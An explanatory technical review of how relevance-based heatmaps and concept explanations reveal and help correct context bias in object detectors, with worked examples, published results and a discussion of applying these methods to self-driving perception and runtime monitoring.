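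A detector can reasonably use the road as evidence for a distant car, whose few dozen pixels could otherwise show a rubbish bin or a rock. But the same reliance on the road is harmful if it makes the detector miss a nearby car, in plain view, that has slid onto a grass verge. A channel for road surface could have a high context score in both situations, so we can't tell from the score whether the reliance is harmful.

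Detectors also appear to rely on the background in street scenes. Son and colleagues took a detector trained on Cityscapes and set the activations in road areas of an early layer to zero. This harmed detection much more than zeroing the activations in sky areas, especially for small vehicles. Some of that dependence may be reasonable, since small vehicles show little detail.

The same study shows that a ranking of contexts isn't enough, because even the top-ranked context for a class can have very little effect. The researchers removed one type of background at a time and divided the number of changed detections by the number of labelled objects. In the synthetic dataset Virtual KITTI, cars were more strongly associated with buildings than with other backgrounds, but the highest ratio for any background was only 0.03.

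Sometimes the surroundings are part of what a class means. Cityscapes has separate classes for "person" and "rider", and a rider is a person on a vehicle. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues found in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (2019) that a segmentation network used the motorbike to label its rider correctly. In another image, the network labelled a cyclist's legs as "rider" but the upper body as "person", and the bicycle had influenced only the label of the legs. The network would probably have done better here if it had used more context.

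Hoyer and colleagues' method starts with only the object visible and looks for the smallest part of the surroundings that has to be restored for the network to recover its original score. If the object alone is enough, the map is empty. Relevance propagation has no equivalent, because it divides the score among everything that contributed to it, whether or not it was necessary. They also give an example of harmful context, in which a network labelled a cow on a road as a horse but labelled it correctly once they removed the surroundings.

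One way to separate the two kinds of context is to remove the object from one copy of an image and its context from another, then compare the scores for that object. Shetty and colleagues did this with an image classifier and COCO photographs. For a picture with a keyboard and a monitor, they made one copy without the keyboard and another without the monitor. The score for "keyboard" should be higher in the copy that still contains the keyboard. Averaged over all classes, the classifier failed this test 34% of the time when the researchers used the most damaging removal of another object, and 24% when they averaged over all such removals.

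By the same standard, the detector's use of the road would be acceptable as long as a clearly visible car without a road gets a higher "car" score than a road without a car. A fair test would need to include cars of different sizes, because even a person might fail it when the car is tiny.

Shetty and colleagues also tested segmentation in street scenes, where the overlap between the predicted and the true pavement was 0.67 in images with cars and 0.40 in images without them. Scenes without cars may be harder for other reasons, so this difference alone doesn't prove that the network relies on cars. When the researchers removed a car from an image, the network labelled part of the road as pavement, which is stronger evidence because the rest of the scene stayed the same.

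A network's errors can also help identify harmful concepts. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method for image classifiers that discovers concepts and then computes how their activations would have to change to correct each misclassification. A biased concept tends to need more activation when the classifier missed the class, and less when it wrongly reported the class. If a classifier relies on water to recognise boats, for example, strengthening the water concept would help it recognise a boat on a trailer, and weakening the concept would help it stop reporting boats on an empty lake. A context score contains no information about errors, so a similar ranking for detectors would be a useful addition.

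### Objects that disappear

The context score has a gap that matters for safety. It is averaged only over detections, so it leaves out any object that the detector misses because of its background.

Such misses seem to be the main effect of an unfamiliar background. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested five detectors on images with a single object and replaced the background with another photograph. Missed objects rose by 90% for Deformable DETR, 159% for YOLO26 and 227% for Faster R-CNN. False detections fell in all five detectors, by 33% to 61%.

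Pasting an object into a new scene can leave visible traces that confuse a detector, but the researchers report the same pattern in unedited COCO photographs when they compare objects in typical and untypical scenes.

The researchers' analysis suggests that the detectors often missed objects because they failed to form a suitable candidate box, not simply because a score fell just below the threshold. Such misses are harder to explain by starting from a discarded candidate, because there may be no candidate close to the object.

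A tester can use heatmaps of successful detections to decide which backgrounds to change. The tester then has to change those backgrounds to find out how many objects the detector no longer detects.

### Tests with a planted bias

Researchers can test an explanation method by adding an artificial clue to the training images and checking whether the method finds it.

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* describes a detector trained on images with a blue dot added to fire hydrants and another marker added to stop signs. On ordinary test images without markers, the detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed objects and false detections, fell by 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs. Other classes were not affected. The detector had learned to use the markers, but the modest drop suggests that it still used the objects as well.

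A correct map should therefore not highlight the marker every time. When the researchers moved the marker away from a hydrant, the detector mistook the hydrant for a bottle. The D-RISE map highlighted the top of the hydrant, which looks like the top of a bottle.

Hogan's doctoral thesis, *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), is closer to driving, though this part of it uses aerial drone images. Hogan trained a YOLOv5 detector on images with a marker at the centre of every "car" box, and a second detector on the original images as a control. To explain a detection, he divided the area in and around the box into small patches of similar colour, hid different combinations of them, and estimated how much each patch contributed.

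The brightest point of the map fell on the marker in 92% of cases. In a stricter test, the most important patch had to overlap the marker with an IoU of at least 0.5. The method passed for 70% of medium and large boxes but only 52% of boxes less than 27 pixels across. In one example, the marker counted strongly towards "car" in the biased detector and slightly against it in the control. When Hogan removed the marker, the biased detector classified the same car as a van.

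These results show that an explanation method can find a planted clue, but they show little about context. The marker was inside the box, so its context score would be 0 even though the marker has nothing to do with cars. Hogan also searched only the box and a margin around it, and would have missed a clue further away. Finally, the marker was at the centre of the box, so a method that always highlighted the middle would score perfectly.

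Hoyer and colleagues made small grey images of handwritten digits on textured backgrounds. In some training sets, they planted a bias by pairing one digit with one texture. Their own method located the texture precisely in networks that had learned the pairing, while three gradient-based methods gave noisy maps that did not reflect the bias. The study concerns segmentation of very simple images and did not include LRP, so it doesn't settle how well relevance maps would reveal such a bias.

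No one appears to have tested concept-conditional heatmaps for detectors on a deliberately planted bias. Dreyer and colleagues' experiments with dogs and surfboards rely on correlations that were already in COCO, and how strongly the detector actually relies on them is unknown.

A suitable test would put the clue outside the box, for example a traffic cone next to every cyclist in the training images, and would include a control detector trained without the cones. In the biased detector, a channel with high relevance for "cyclist" should have a high context score and a heatmap that lies on the cone. The control should have no such channel. If an isolated cone triggers a false "cyclist" detection, switching off the channel should remove that detection. Repeating the test with cones next to other objects as well as cyclists, as Hoyer and colleagues did with their textures, would also be useful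 because correlations in real driving data are seldom perfect.

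## Can they be used to reduce the bias?

A heatmap does not change the network, so an engineer who finds a bias must still correct it by changing the training images, the weights or the activations.

*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) organises this work as a cycle and applies it to medical image classifiers. The researchers first look for suspicious concepts, for example by viewing the images in which each channel was most relevant. In X-rays of hands, they found a channel for the letter "L", a lead marker that radiologists place beside the hand to show that it is the left one. The images show all hands at a similar size, so the letter looks larger next to a young child's hand, and the network could use it to estimate age. The researchers then label the images that contain the feature, fit a concept vector to it and use the vector to locate the feature's pixels. They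 correct the network, test it again and start over if they find another problem. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the labelling step by using the concept vector to search for affected images that the first round of labels missed.

Corrections often cost some accuracy, so it makes sense to check first whether the output depends on the feature at all.

### Switching off the Clever Hans filters

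A "Clever Hans" feature leads a model to the right answer for an irrelevant reason. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Achtibat and colleagues looked for such features in VGG-16, a classifier trained on the photo collection ImageNet. In one photograph of the class "safe", the ordinary heatmap highlighted a band across the middle, where there was a watermark. The most relevant channels in that region responded to thin white strokes, mostly in written characters.

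The researchers set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four leading classes. They concluded that the channels helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive. They tested only one photograph, so the result doesn't show how much watermarks matter for safes in general.

They then searched for other classes in which one of the channels, number 361, was highly relevant. It responded to similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. But it also responded to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, which are good evidence for "puma" and "spider web". Deleting the channel could therefore make the model worse at recognising these two classes, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the classes affected by the watermarks. Detectors have the same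 problem, since the dog channels that raise "frisbee" scores are presumably also useful for detecting dogs.

### Changing the training images

The most direct way to reduce the bias is to break the correlation in the data, for example by adding images of frisbees without dogs or removing some of the images that show both. A tester can use heatmaps to decide which images to add or remove.

*S²COPE* (2026) tests bias removal on 29,967 photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured calibration patches appear beside benign lesions. The method discovered concepts such as "orange circular marker" without any labels for the patches. The researchers used these concepts to filter out images with patches, then retrained the final classifier. Inserting a patch into a correctly classified malignant image caused an error 74.9% of the time before the correction and 59.9% afterwards, so the bias was smaller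 but still strong. The filter had found 83.4% of the images with patches, leaving about one in six in the training data, and the rest of the network was not retrained.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Retraining a large network is expensive, and a feature may be spread over many channels. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced class artifact compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that correct a network along a concept vector. One version, P-ClArC, works while the network is running and needs no training. It changes the activations $a$ of one layer to

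$$a' = a - \big(v \cdot (a - \bar{z})\big)\, v$$

where $v$ is a concept vector of length 1 for the unwanted feature and $\bar{z}$ is the average activation over images without that feature. The activation along $v$ then always has the value that is normal for clean images.

In the three-pixel network from earlier, channels A and B have activations of 3 and 4, and the "person" score is A + 0.5B = 5. Suppose their averages are 3 and 1 without the background clue. If the vector is (0, 1), the correction changes B to 1 and leaves A at 3. The score drops to 3.5, the same as when we set the background pixel to 0.

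Now suppose the vector is slightly wrong and points along (0.6, 0.8). The difference from the clean average is (0, 3), and its dot product with the vector is 2.4. The correction subtracts 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, 1.92), which leaves A at 1.56 and B at 2.08. The score falls to 2.6. The correction has removed almost half of channel A, which responds only to the person, and left some of the background clue in place.

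*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of damage in skin-lesion classifiers. Removing the directions for plasters, skin markings and light reflections lowered accuracy on images without these features from 83.3% to 61.0% for ResNet-18, and from 85.3% to 51.5% for EfficientNet-B0. The direction for reflections also covered pale patches of skin, which may matter for the diagnosis.

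Their remedy is to apply the correction only under certain conditions, for example when the network predicts a class that the unwanted feature is known to make more likely. In the hurdle example, the correction would suppress stripes when the network predicts "horse" but not when it predicts "zebra". With this rule, ResNet-18 kept its 83.3% accuracy on clean images. When the researchers pasted a reflection onto every test image, its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 50.1% without any correction and 45.1% with the correction always on.

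This would be harder in a detector. A classifier makes one prediction per image, so it can rerun its last layers with the corrected activations. In a detector, the scores of all boxes are computed from the same activations, so a correction meant for a horse would also affect a zebra standing next to it. The detector would have to rerun its later layers separately for each correction and then combine the results.

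### Penalising the network during training

Another approach is to train the network a little further with a penalty for using the unwanted feature. One such method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), penalises the gradient at the pixels where the feature appears. It needs a mask of the feature in each image and can't handle a feature that covers the whole image, such as unusual brightness.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, penalise the network's sensitivity to a concept vector instead, so they only need to know which images contain the feature. They add this term to the usual training loss:

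$$L_{RR} = \big(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $f(a)$ is the network's output computed from the activations $a$, and $\nabla_a f(a)$ is its gradient. The penalty is zero when a small step along $v$ does not change the output. The researchers freeze the layers up to the chosen one because $v$ would otherwise stop matching the concept.

In the three-pixel network, the gradient is the weights of the two channels, (1, 0.5). With the vector (0, 1), the penalty is 0.5² = 0.25, and training reduces it by moving channel B's weight towards 0. With the inaccurate vector (0.6, 0.8), the weights (1, −0.75) also give a penalty of 0, although the score still depends on B. So this method also needs a good vector. Dreyer and colleagues got the best corrections with vectors that follow the difference between average activations, rather than with vectors from trained classifiers. *SwordBench* (2026)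 reports that the vectors that separate a concept perfectly don't always give the largest gains from debiasing.

Dreyer and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks. In three, they added an artificial clue: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a nearly invisible pattern in skin images, and a timestamp in ImageNet photographs. The fourth used celebrity portraits, in which people with visible collars are rarely blonde. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images, then on images with the clue.

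| Correction | X-rays | Skin | ImageNet | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% / 46.3% | 81.8% / 56.8% | 66.7% / 52.9% | 96.8% / 58.3% |
| Penalty on pixels (RRR) | 74.5% / 47.9% | 78.7% / 61.1% | 66.4% / 59.1% | 95.5% / 74.7% |
| Removing the direction (P-ClArC) | 75.0% / 70.7% | 60.8% / 59.9% | 67.0% / 61.7% | 96.5% / 64.4% |
| Penalty on the direction | 71.1% / 74.2% | 78.5% / 71.2% | 66.5% / 64.0% | 95.8% / 75.3% |

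The penalty on the direction gave the best or joint-best accuracy on images with the clue in all 12 combinations of task and network. It lowered accuracy on clean images by up to four percentage points for ResNet-18, and by more for some other networks. It can also target a single class. The researchers trained a network to ignore timestamps when scoring "tench", a fish, without harming its recognition of digital clocks. For VGG-16, the penalty on the direction added about 20% to the training time, compared with 73% for the penalty on pixels.

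For detectors, a penalty could use existing labels. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) describes training losses that penalise relevance outside an object's mask or box. One rewards a high share of relevance inside the box, so it would push the context score towards 0. However, it would discourage all use of context, including the road that helps a detector recognise a distant car.

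### Lower relevance is not the same as less bias

*Reveal to Revise* contains good evidence against relying on a second heatmap, in which the background has gone dark, to confirm that a correction worked. Pahde and colleagues added text to 10% of the melanoma images in a skin dataset so that their classifiers learned to use it. They then fine-tuned the last layers with several corrections and measured the share of relevance that fell on the text, as well as the accuracy when every test image contained it.

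| Network and correction | Relevance on the text | Accuracy with text added | Accuracy on original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, none | 76.3% | 19.1% | 86.9% |
| VGG-16, penalty on pixels | 12.0% | 32.4% | 85.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, none | 63.9% | 30.2% | 90.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC | 65.6% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

In VGG-16, the relevance on the text fell by more than four fifths, yet the network still misclassified two thirds of the images with text. In EfficientNet-B0, the relevance rose slightly, while accuracy on images with text more than doubled. A-ClArC adds the concept's direction to the activations of all training images, so the text no longer helps distinguish the classes. Pahde and colleagues suggest that this encourages the network to find other ways to recognise the classes but doesn't directly penalise its use of the text.

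The effects were smaller for real features. The researchers corrected VGG-16 for skin markings, plasters and rulers in turn. Relevance on plasters fell from 45.5% to 15.7%, and accuracy on images with an added plaster rose from 71.5% to 74.5%. Accuracy on the original images fell only slightly, from 80.1% to 79.9%. The researchers found no new biases afterwards but warn that retraining more of the network might introduce some.

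*What is Missing?* (2026) describes a bias that survived correction in another form. A skin-lesion classifier had learned that coloured patches indicate a benign lesion. After training with an ordinary penalty on the patches, it did well on images without them, so the correction seemed to have worked. But it still misclassified malignant lesions when the researchers inserted a patch, because it had learned to treat the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. An ordinary heatmap can't easily show this, since there are no patch pixels to highlight. The researchers removed the reliance by also penalising the patches' relevance for the other class.

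Similarly, if we penalise a detector for using a red cycle lane as evidence for "cyclist", it might still treat an ordinary road as evidence against "cyclist". The test images would therefore have to include cyclists on ordinary roads.

### Corrections tested on detectors

All the corrections so far concern classifiers. In *Explain to Fix*, Gudovskiy, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to correct a detector. They explained the outputs of SSD by estimating how much each patch of the image raised or lowered a score. To study missed objects, they lowered the detection threshold from 50% to 1% and picked the candidate boxes that best matched the labelled objects. In one example, a bus scored only 48%, and the map showed that a car in front of it had lowered the score. They found that nearby objects of another class and unfamiliar background textures often caused misses.

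The researchers suggested finding or generating more training images with the features that caused the failures, then retraining the detector. Although the study's title implies a fix, they only diagnosed the failures and didn't retrain the detector, so there are no before-and-after figures for detection accuracy.

More recent work has tested corrections on detectors without using heatmaps to choose them. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, trained the detector Co-DINO on COCO photographs with extra objects pasted in. Ordinary copy-and-paste training picks these objects at random. The researchers instead favoured objects that seldom appear with the largest object $a$ in the photograph. They chose an object of class $j$ with a probability proportional to

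$$\exp\left(3.5 \times \frac{1 - \mathrm{NPMI}(a, j)}{2}\right)$$

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) measures how often two classes appear together. It ranges from −1 for classes that never appear together to 1 for classes that always do, and 0 means they appear together as often as chance would predict. A class with an NPMI of −1 is about eight times as likely to be pasted in as one with an NPMI of 0.2.

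The next table gives average precision (AP) for all test photographs, for those in which an object appears with objects that usually accompany it, and for those in which it appears with objects that usually don't.

| Training | All | Typical | Untypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.8 | 53.2 | 44.0 | 9.2 |
| Mosaic (joins several photographs) | 45.8 | 46.1 | 39.7 | 6.4 |
| Random copy-and-paste | 52.1 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 9.0 |
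| Copy-and-paste with the new rule | 52.9 | 54.0 | 45.5 | 8.5 |

Mosaic produced the smallest gap, but only because it made the detector worse at everything. Any claim that a smaller gap means less bias should therefore include both accuracies. Both improved with the new rule, though most of the gap remained. The last row also includes a short extra training stage with generated scenes and the averaging of two networks' weights, so the table doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

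The results for a second detector, Grounding DINO, were weaker. With a different pasting method, the rule raised overall AP from 58.7 to 58.9 but slightly lowered AP for objects shown with others they don't usually appear with, from 54.1 to 53.7. The gains were larger on artificial scenes. However, Gairola and colleagues used the same image generator for those test scenes and their extra training scenes, so the results on natural photographs are a better guide.

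Zlotnikov and colleagues also retrained detectors on images with altered contexts. They report that these detectors performed better on both original and altered test images than detectors trained only on the original dataset, although retraining recovered only part of the lost performance. Son and colleagues propose mask pooling, a change to the network itself, to reduce context bias when a detector is applied to a new type of scene.

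These studies suggest that we can reduce a detector's context bias without losing accuracy. They don't show that concept-conditional heatmaps help, because a table of which objects appear together was enough to choose the pasted objects. Heatmaps might help more with features that nobody has labelled, such as hurdle bars or road paint. A fair test would give two teams the same budget for new training images, let only one use the heatmaps, and compare the resulting detectors.

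The YOLOv3 detector trained with dots on fire hydrants would be a good starting point for testing a correction. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* reports that moving a dot could trigger false detections, make the detector miss an object, or change the size of a box. A successful correction would have to remove all three effects without making ordinary hydrants harder to find.

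### Pedestrians whom a detector misses more often

"Bias" can also mean that a detector works less well for some groups of people. Researchers have examined pedestrian detectors for differences by age, gender and skin tone since at least 2019, and *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) analyses fairness by pose and occlusion in pedestrian detection for driving. A finding about one detector may not apply to another with different training images, so each needs its own test.

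Such a test needs the miss rate for each group. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a test set contains 1,000 adults and 100 children, and the detector misses 100 adults and 25 children. The overall miss rate is 11.4%, close to the adults' 10%, even though the detector misses 25% of the children. Heatmaps wouldn't reveal this difference either, because the maps for the 75 detected children could look normal, and there is no detection to explain for the 25 it missed.

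Once the rates show a gap, the tester needs to find its cause. Children are shorter than adults, so they cover fewer pixels at the same distance, and parked cars hide them more easily. The tester should first compare children and adults with bounding boxes of the same height and similar visibility and lighting. If the gap disappears, the detector has a general problem with small or hidden people, which affects children more.

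If the gap remains, concept-conditional heatmaps might show, for example, that a channel for long, striding legs contributes much more to the scores of adults than to those of children. The tester could then switch off that channel and measure each group's miss rate again. When the detector misses a child, the tester could also trace the scores of the candidate boxes it discarded. *From Hope to Safety* gives a small example of this kind of diagnosis, using portraits. The dataset contained many dark-haired men in suits, and the heatmaps showed that a network had learned to use collars as evidence against blonde hair.

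Making a detector less sensitive to a group's characteristics doesn't guarantee equal miss rates. Suppose a detector misses people with dark skin more often at night. An engineer could penalise its sensitivity to a concept vector for skin tone, but if the cause is low contrast between the person and the road, the detector would still miss them. A camera that works better in low light, or more training images taken at night, might help more.

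## Do the methods carry over to the perception systems of self-driving cars?

No published study appears to have applied relevance propagation to an object detector trained on KITTI, BDD100K or nuScenes, three widely used collections of driving data. Dreyer and colleagues tested L-CRP on two detectors trained on COCO, which does include cars, bicycles and traffic lights.

They used driving images only for UNet, a segmentation network. They shrank these images, which came from Cityscapes, from 2,048 by 1,024 pixels to 512 by 256, so a pedestrian 80 pixels tall became 20 pixels tall. The network's mean intersection over union (the overlap between predicted and labelled areas, averaged over the classes) was only 35.1%. Leading networks had passed 80% on Cityscapes several years earlier.

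The context score also worked least well on this network. Its correlation with background sensitivity was 0.55, well below the values for both detectors, and a score based on activations did almost as well (0.50). The cause could be the street scenes, the weak network or the difference between segmentation and detection.

### Small objects in crowded scenes

Nogueira, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bounding Boxes in Deep Object Detectors Using Post Hoc Methods*, tested other heatmap methods on driving images. They trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 on KITTI and used the methods to explain where the detectors placed their boxes. Computing a gradient requires a single number to start from, so they converted each box to the length or slope of its diagonal.

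For Faster R-CNN, the table shows how often the brightest point of a heatmap fell inside the box. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that passes only positive values back to the image.

| Method | Brightest point inside the box |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 76% |
| D-RISE, comparing location only | 75% |
| D-RISE, comparing location and class | 72% |
| Grad-CAM | 44% |

Guided backpropagation scored highest, but its maps were scattered pixels that were hard to interpret, and Nogueira and colleagues preferred D-RISE. Like other tests of location, this one doesn't show whether a map is faithful.

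Grad-CAM often highlighted neighbouring objects as well. It averages a channel's gradient over all positions and multiplies the channel's whole activation map by that average. If a channel for wheels contributes to the detection of one car, the heatmap can highlight the wheels of every car in the scene. LRP computes a separate relevance for each position, so it should have this problem less often in crowded scenes, but this still needs testing on driving images.

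Small objects are a greater concern for the context score. The average object in KITTI covered 9,097 pixels, about a quarter of the average in Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Suppose a heatmap spreads relevance evenly over a box and a two-pixel margin around it. For a box of 190 by 190 pixels, close to the Pascal VOC average, 4% of the relevance would lie outside the box. For a distant pedestrian in a box of 20 by 20 pixels, the share would be 31%, even if the detector used the same features. Testers would have to compare context scores only among boxes of similar size.

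### Detectors built on transformers

DETR, a transformer detector from 2020, starts with a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains that each query collects information from the image and can specialise in predicting a specific object. The queries also exchange information, which helps them predict different objects, so the network itself avoids duplicate boxes. In principle, a relevance map could show how information from one query lowered another's score.

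The difficulty for LRP lies in the attention layers, through which the queries collect this information. For each image position $i$, the layer computes a raw score $x_i$, which measures how well the features there match the query. It converts the scores to weights $a_i$ that add up to 1, then uses the weights to combine the features $v_i$ into an output:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

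Suppose a position on a pedestrian has a raw score of 1.39 and a position on the road has a raw score of 0. These scores give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the feature values at the two positions are 4 and 3, the output is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8.

We could treat the weights as constants. The output is then an ordinary weighted sum, and LRP gives 3.2 to the pedestrian's features and 0.6 to the road's. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) calls this rule CP-LRP. The rule has the same weakness as the gate rule for PIDNet, because it gives no relevance to whatever determined the weights. If a zebra crossing caused the large weight on the pedestrian's position, the map would not show that influence.

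Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also pass relevance through the weights. They split the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. In our example, the features receive 1.6 and 0.3, and so do the weights. For the step from raw scores to weights, they use a linear approximation around the current input, which gives

$$R_{x_i} = x_i \left( R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_j R_{a_j} \right)$$

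The pedestrian's raw score receives a relevance of 1.39 × (1.6 − 0.8 × 1.9) = 0.11, and the road's receives 0. The remaining 1.79 goes to a constant in the approximation and never reaches the image. The pixels' relevances can therefore add up to less than the class score, which makes them harder to interpret as shares of that score.

Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than earlier methods on several language models and vision transformers. It also assigns a relevance to every internal unit, which concept-conditional heatmaps require. However, there appears to be no published test of AttnLRP on an object detector.

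Researchers also disagree about the LRP rules. *Revisiting LRP* criticises existing versions for ignoring positional encoding, the numbers that give a transformer the position of each part of its input. Leaving it out breaks conservation and could hide useful evidence in a detector, since a car's vertical position in the image helps to distinguish it from a sign or a balcony.

A practical obstacle is that engineers have had to adapt LRP to each new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which instead follows the record of operations the software already keeps for computing gradients. This could make it easier to run LRP on an unfamiliar detector, but engineers would still have to check that the results are faithful.

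### Several cameras, video and lidar

Many driving systems combine images from several cameras into one top-down grid and detect objects there. A relevance map for one of these detections has to cover the images from all the cameras. If a van is partly in the front camera's image and partly in the side camera's, the map could show how much each image contributed to the van's detection score.

To get from images to a grid, some networks estimate how far away each part of an image is, then multiply its features by the estimated probability of each distance. If an LRP rule gives all the relevance to the features, the heatmap leaves out the clues that the network used to estimate distance. These clues matter because a wrong distance can make the network place a detected car in the wrong lane, even when it classifies the car correctly.

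The context score would also need to change, because these detectors output three-dimensional boxes. A tester would have to project each box into every camera image before measuring the relevance outside it. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) presents one way to produce heatmaps for such detectors.

When a detector processes video, its input also includes earlier images. It may recognise a cyclist behind a parked van because the cyclist was visible a second ago. If the heatmap covers only the current image, the relevance of the earlier images is missing from it or, worse, seems to come from the van.

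Lidar produces a cloud of points instead of an image. A common type of detector groups the points into grid cells and then applies convolutional layers, so LRP could run through most of the network unchanged. *XC* (2022) uses gradient-based methods on a detector of this type, and its maps have one value per cell instead of one per point.

*OccAM's Laser* (2022) obtains a value for each point by running the detector on random subsets of the point cloud. It makes a separate map for every detection and, like D-RISE, accounts for both the class and the location of the box. Distant objects have few points, so removing points at the same rate everywhere could erase them while barely affecting nearby objects. The method therefore adjusts the rate to the local density.

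Both LRP and point removal can miss the importance of empty space. A car blocks the laser and leaves an area without points behind it, which a detector could use as evidence. Point removal can't test this area because there are no points to remove. The simple LRP formula would give empty cells no relevance because their input is 0. The flat rule would give them some, but it would give every cell under a filter the same share.

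### The cost of explaining every detection

Dreyer and colleagues took their estimate of seconds for L-CRP and minutes for masking from earlier work, and did not time either method on their detectors. Even a few seconds would be too slow to explain every detection while driving. Suppose a camera takes 10 images per second, the detector finds seven objects in each, and one explanation takes a second. Each image would need seven seconds, but a new one arrives every tenth of a second, so the method would be 70 times too slow. D-RISE, at 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3, would be 700 times too slow.

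Concept-conditional heatmaps require extra computation because each concept needs its own pass from the chosen layer to the image. A monitor that uses only the channels' relevances can skip these passes, because a single backward pass from the class score to the chosen layer gives the relevances of all the channels in that layer.

A backward pass also needs the activations from the forward pass, which a detector can normally discard as it runs. According to the documentation of LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers. The documentation also states that the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of layers, but this can only refer to the number of passes, since each pass takes longer in a deeper network.

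Heydari and colleagues describe their explanations of drone images as compatible with near real-time operation, but give no timings. For now, explaining recorded drives is more realistic, because an engineer can choose which detections to explain and wait for the results.

### Flagging unusual detections

No one could look at 70 explanations per second, even if the heatmaps were quick to compute. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) proposes prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which automatically compare each prediction with typical ones from the training data.

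For every training image of a class, PCX computes a vector $\nu$ that contains the relevance of each channel. It then fits several clusters to these vectors:

$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Each cluster is a normal distribution $\mathcal{N}$ with a centre $\mu_i$, called a prototype, and a spread $\Sigma_i$, and $\lambda_i$ is its share of the data. A new prediction with a low $\log p(\nu)$ is unusual for its class, and PCX can flag it.

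Several clusters are better than one average because a network can recognise a class in different ways. Suppose wheels supply 60% of the relevance and windscreens 20% for cars seen from the side, but 10% and 70% for cars seen from the front. If both views are equally common, the averages are 35% for wheels and 45% for windscreens. A detection with these values would look typical under a single average, although it resembles neither view.

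Dreyer and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a photograph that a classifier labelled "flamingo". The table gives the share of relevance for three channels.

| Channel | Photograph | Nearest prototype | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 4.6% | 4.3% | +0.3 |
| Water | 4.3% | 2.3% | +2.0 |
| Red colour | 1.3% | 4.3% | −3.0 |

The network relied on feathers about as much as usual, on water more than usual, and on red much less than usual. An ordinary explanation would list the three channels without showing that this combination is unusual.

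The prototypes also revealed problems in ImageNet's training data, including lynxes behind fences and dogs with tennis balls. Such biases limit PCX as a monitor. If a bias is common in the training data, it forms its own cluster, and predictions that depend on it look normal. For example, a detector that relies on red cycle lanes would produce typical explanations for cyclists on red lanes, and PCX might instead flag a correctly detected cyclist on an ordinary road.

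The 2024 study tested only image classifiers. Heydari and colleagues were the first to apply PCX to a detector. They used their YOLOv6 car detector, which they had trained on 435 drone images and whose channel relevances they had tested by concept flipping. They fitted four clusters, which corresponded to white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a mixed group of blurry cars. The blurry group made up 11% of the training examples, and the researchers suggest warning users when a new detection falls into it.

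In one validation image, the detector mistook a window on a roof for a white car. PCX flagged the detection because a channel that the researchers named "white vehicle side windows" had much more relevance than in the nearest prototype. This single example shows that PCX can catch such an error, but the study doesn't report how many false detections PCX caught or how many correct ones it flagged. The detector made enough errors for such a count, since its F1 score of 0.571 means about three errors, including both missed cars and false detections, for every two correct detections.

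The researchers took the clusters from the first block of the network, where each channel responds to a small patch of the image. This may explain why the clusters differ mainly in colour. It also makes the name "white vehicle side windows" doubtful, because a channel that covers only a few pixels might respond to any pale edge. Clusters from a later layer might be more informative about the parts of a car.

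False alarms matter a great deal in a car. At 70 detections per second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them would raise 42 false alarms per minute. It could ignore flags that last for only one image, but it would then react later to real errors.

Clustering by relevance can also help engineers before a car is on the road. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) describes HUDD, an earlier method that uses LRP to group images by the relevance of a network's internal units. An engineer can then examine a group of similar cases instead of each image separately.

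In 2023, Keser and colleagues proposed a different concept-based monitor for driving. They check a detector's output with a small, separate classifier that first predicts named concepts and then uses them to predict the class. If that class differs from the detector's, the detection is suspect. This method needs no backward pass or access to the detector's internals, but someone has to choose and label the concepts. It also can't show what the detector relied on, because it only tests whether a second network supports the detection. PCX uses the detector's own relevances, so it could flag a correct detection made for an unusual reason.

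Neither monitor can flag a pedestrian whom the detector missed, because both start from a detection.

### Did the object affect the driving?

A heatmap can show why a detector reported a car, but not whether that car made the self-driving vehicle brake. To find out, researchers change the objects that the planner receives and compare the resulting plans.

*Attention Is Not Relevance* does this in more than 80,000 simulated scenes with PlanT 2.0, a transformer that plans a route from a list of objects. The researchers removed one object at a time and calculated its relevance to the driving as

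$$R = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\text{ADE}}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

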